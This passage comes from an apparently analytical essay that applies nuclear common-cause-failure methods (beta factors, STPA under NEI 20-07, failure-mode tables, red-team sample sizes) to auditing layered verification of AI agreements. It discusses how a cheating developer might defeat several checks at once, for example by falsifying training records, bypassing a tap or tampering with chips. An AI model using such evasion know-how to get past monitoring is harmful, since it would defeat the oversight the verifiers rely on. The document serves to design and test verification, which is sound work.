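| The specification is wrong (the attestation design for the first two pairs, the required contents of the record for the third) | Nothing | The tap | Nothing |
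| The prover can work unobserved in the server hall | Nothing, if one physical attack works on both chips | Nothing, if the prover can also bypass the tap | Inspectors, if the record is true |

The result is a chart of what still works after each failure and a list of the failures that leave nothing working. It shows why the pair with one record should not pass.

The chart also shows a gap in the highest-scoring pair, the chip and the tap. They earn points under all seven attributes, but someone who can work unobserved beside the servers may be able to tamper with the chips and run a cable around the tap. Because both layers depend on who can enter the room, the remedy is guards, cameras or seals rather than another difference between the layers.

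Counting the empty cells would have the same flaw as the score, because some failures are much easier to cause than others. The last pair's apparent strength in two rows adds little protection, since a prover who can falsify the record does not need to bribe a chip maker or enter the server hall unobserved.

The method needs one change for use against a cheating prover. Preckshot postulates one shared failure at a time, which is reasonable for accidents, but a prover can combine attacks. If it corrupts the maker of the AI chip and bypasses the tap, both layers in the second pair fail. Ten possible weaknesses give 45 combinations of two and 120 of three, so the analyst has to limit which combinations to consider. The best limit is probably the prover's likely budget, though the verifier can only estimate it.

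The method also gives no probabilities, so it can lead to heavy spending on unlikely problems. EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry, makes this complaint about reactors in its *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004). EPRI considers it too restrictive to assume that a software common-cause failure is certain to happen. It argues that plant owners and the NRC sometimes spend significant resources on events and backup systems that matter little to the plant's overall risk.

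### Estimating the share of common failures

Beta factors are one way to estimate how likely a shared failure is. A beta factor, β, is the share of a system's failures that also disable its redundant partner. If each of two layers fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

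Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, contains a checklist for estimating β. The analyst answers questions about separation, diversity, complexity, procedures, training and the environment. Favourable answers add points, and good diagnostic tests can add more, because they may reveal the first failure before the second occurs. The total determines β, which can be 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% for two redundant sensors, and 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% for two redundant logic units.

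Suppose each layer misses 10% of violations and β is 5%. The share that escapes both is

0.05 × 0.1 + (0.95 × 0.1)² = 0.014,

or 1.4%, compared with 1% if the layers failed independently. Unlike a diversity score, this is a prediction that someone could compare with records of actual failures.

But the checklist covers hardware failures, not errors in software or requirements. Its maximum β is also too low for some AI layers. The worst possible answers give two sensors a β of 10%, so the formula predicts that 1.8% of violations escape both. For a false record that defeats both the proof and the inspectors, the real β is 100%.

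β is also an average over all the ways in which a system fails, whereas a cheating prover will look for the shared ones.

EPRI has its own guidance on estimating beta factors for digital equipment in reactors. It says there is no consensus method for precisely estimating how likely software-based equipment is to fail, but considers qualitative estimates good enough to show where the main risks are. Relying on qualitative estimates is more convincing for a plant with a detailed risk model than for AI verification, which has no such model.

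### Scoring controls against hazards

The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US nuclear industry, has proposed an alternative that starts from harmful actions. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft known as NEI 20-07, is for digital systems that are important to safety. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that car makers and airlines also use. The procedure is as follows:

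1. An analyst assumes that the digital system fails completely and uses the plant's risk model to calculate how much more often core damage and large releases of radioactivity would occur. This determines how much the applicant has to reduce the risk.
2. A team from several disciplines lists the losses it wants to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and the "unsafe control actions" that could lead to those hazards.
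3. The team works out how each unsafe action could come about and chooses control methods to prevent it or limit its effects.
4. The team scores the effectiveness of these methods and compares the scores with a benchmark. The benchmark is higher if the required reduction in risk is greater.

Diversity is only one possible control method, and applicants can do without it. But if the complete failure in the first step would raise the risk above a set limit, they have to change the design.

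In an AI agreement, an unsafe action might be the verifier certifying compliance while the prover is training a forbidden model. A false training record could cause this even if no equipment fails and the inspectors do their job, so someone who looked only for broken parts could miss the problem. A power meter whose readings the prover can't alter would be a suitable control.

The scoring step has the same weakness as the diversity score. An analyst can call a control method strong or weak without being able to say that two weak methods equal a strong one. The institute's 2021 slides, posted on the NRC website, call the scoring qualitative. The institute met NRC staff in July of that year to discuss the proposal. *Summary of the Public Meeting to Discuss the Nuclear Energy Institute's Pre-Submittal* (Govan, 2021) records a request for the technical basis for scoring each method and for accumulating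 the scores.

Critics had also objected to an earlier draft, including Scarola's firm, Nuclear Automation Engineering. The firm argued that a good design process alone was not enough to rule out CCFs, and that a record of no such failures in systems built to IEC 61508 was weak evidence about nuclear applications.

The 2021 draft conflicted with the NRC's policy at the time, as the Nuclear Energy Institute acknowledged when it recommended changing that policy. In January 2022 the NRC refused to waive its fees for reviewing the draft. It said a review for endorsement would be "premature" because the draft was contrary to policy, but that it welcomed new approaches and was considering how to expand the policy.

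The Commission did so in May 2023, and the institute produced a new draft two months later. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) presents the method as a safety case, a structured argument linking claims to evidence, which each applicant has to complete with evidence about its own system. The institute also argues that diverse systems address only some sources of CCF and make a plant more complex and expensive to run. NRC staff scheduled a meeting to discuss their questions about the draft in April 2024. The NRC's *Summary of July 23 and 24, 2025, Public Meeting* (2025) concerns another version, so the method was still under discussion four years after the 2021 draft.

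A verifier could use the second and third steps without waiting for the outcome. The first and fourth depend on a risk model, so they would be much harder to adapt.

### Tables of techniques and failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025) use a simpler method in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They ask how much protection a developer gets from combining several imperfect techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. To answer this, they compare seven techniques with seven failure modes, which are conditions that could make a technique fail. If all the techniques had the same failure modes, combining them would add no protection.

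A verifier could draw up a similar table with a row for each layer and a column for each failure mode. The table would show which failure modes threaten several layers, without needing weights or a risk model, and a critic could dispute any single cell.

The weakness is that readers will be tempted to count the cells, even though some failure modes account for more failures than others. Suppose two layers share one of seven failure modes, which accounts for 60% of all expected failures, while another two share four that account for 5% each. The first pair is three times as exposed to shared failures, despite having fewer failure modes in common.

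The table also contains less information than the chart of postulated failures. It can show that a false record would mislead the inspectors, but not whether a power meter elsewhere would still reveal the violation. It is therefore most useful for quickly deciding which failures to postulate.

### Counting joint failures in attack exercises

The methods above rely mostly on judgement, but a verifier can also measure joint failures directly. It would hire a red team, a group that plays the part of the prover and tries to break the rule without either layer noticing. If the team makes n independent attempts and none gets past both layers, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is at most r, provided that

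(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small rates, n has to be about 3/r. If one attempt succeeds, the verifier needs more attempts to support the same claim.

| Claimed maximum rate of joint failure | Attempts needed if none succeeds | Attempts needed if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Suppose each layer by itself misses 10% of violations. An exercise with 29 attempts and no joint failure can't show that the second layer adds anything, because it supports only a joint miss rate of at most 10%, which the first layer achieves alone. Even 299 attempts without a joint failure would support only a rate of at most 1%, which is the rate that independence predicts.

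The verifier can save money if one layer is cheap to run and the other expensive. A violation escapes only if both layers miss it, so the verifier only has to run the expensive layer on the attempts that the cheap one missed. If the cheap layer misses 10% of 1,000 attempts, the expensive layer has to be run on only about 100.

These figures assume that every attempt is a separate test, but red teams tend to reuse methods. Suppose a team makes 300 attempts using ten methods, and every attempt with a given method has the same outcome. The exercise is then equivalent to ten trials. If none succeeds, the verifier can claim only that the joint failure rate is at most 26%.

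A more serious problem is that a prover does not choose its methods at random. One success in 473 attempts would support a maximum success rate of 1%, but if the successful trick is repeatable, the prover can use it every time. The verifier should treat any joint failure as a weakness to repair, then test the layers again.

If no attempt succeeds, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the red team was. A small team without inside help may fail where a government would succeed. The verifier should therefore publish the number of attempts and the team's budget, time and access. The team also has to attack the layers as installed, including their maintenance arrangements and data storage, because a laboratory copy may lack a weakness that the installed layers share. Under a similar NRC condition, applicants who rely on testing to rule out a CCF must test a system that accurately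 represents the one they install.

### A possible audit sequence

An auditor could combine these methods without giving points for differences. The following sequence is a proposal, not an established procedure:

1. Use the seven attributes as a checklist. The auditor records how two layers differ, asks for evidence of each difference, and lists everything that the layers share.
2. Set minimum requirements instead of adding up points. Both layers must be able to detect the same violation. At least one must use evidence that the prover does not write, and no single supplier, contractor or maintenance tool may be able to alter both results.
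3. Postulate failures. The auditor assumes that the prover controls each shared item in turn, then combinations that the prover could afford, and records what would still reveal the violation.
4. Run adversarial tests. A red team starts with the cheapest joint defeat that the third step has revealed and reports what it tried, at what cost and with what access.

The proof and the inspectors that rely on the same record would fail at the second step, because the prover writes all the evidence both use. The pair from two chip makers might pass that step, but at the third the auditor would find that a flaw in the published design defeats both. The chip and the tap would also reach the third step, where the auditor would find that both depend on access to the server hall. The verifier could then add cameras and seals before paying for a red team.

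The result would be a statement about a particular violation, not a score. For example, an auditor might report that two layers can detect an overlong training run unless the prover gets into the server hall unobserved, and that a red team with $2 million and six months failed to get in that way. Such statements are harder to compare across agreements than scores, but the verifier can use them to decide what to protect.

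The best argument against this sequence comes from the original reason for using diversity. Preckshot observes that engineers cannot predict every CCF and recommends diversity as a defence against the ones they miss. An auditor can postulate only failures that someone has thought of, so a prover needs to find just one new failure to defeat the layers. Differences between layers beyond the minimum might stop such an attack, but the sequence gives no credit for them, so verifiers would have little reason to add them.

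An auditor could partly meet this objection by preferring the more diverse of two arrangements that pass all four steps. Verifiers would then have some reason to add differences, but no way to decide how much to spend on them. For that, someone would have to estimate how much protection each difference provides, a problem the nuclear weights have not solved.
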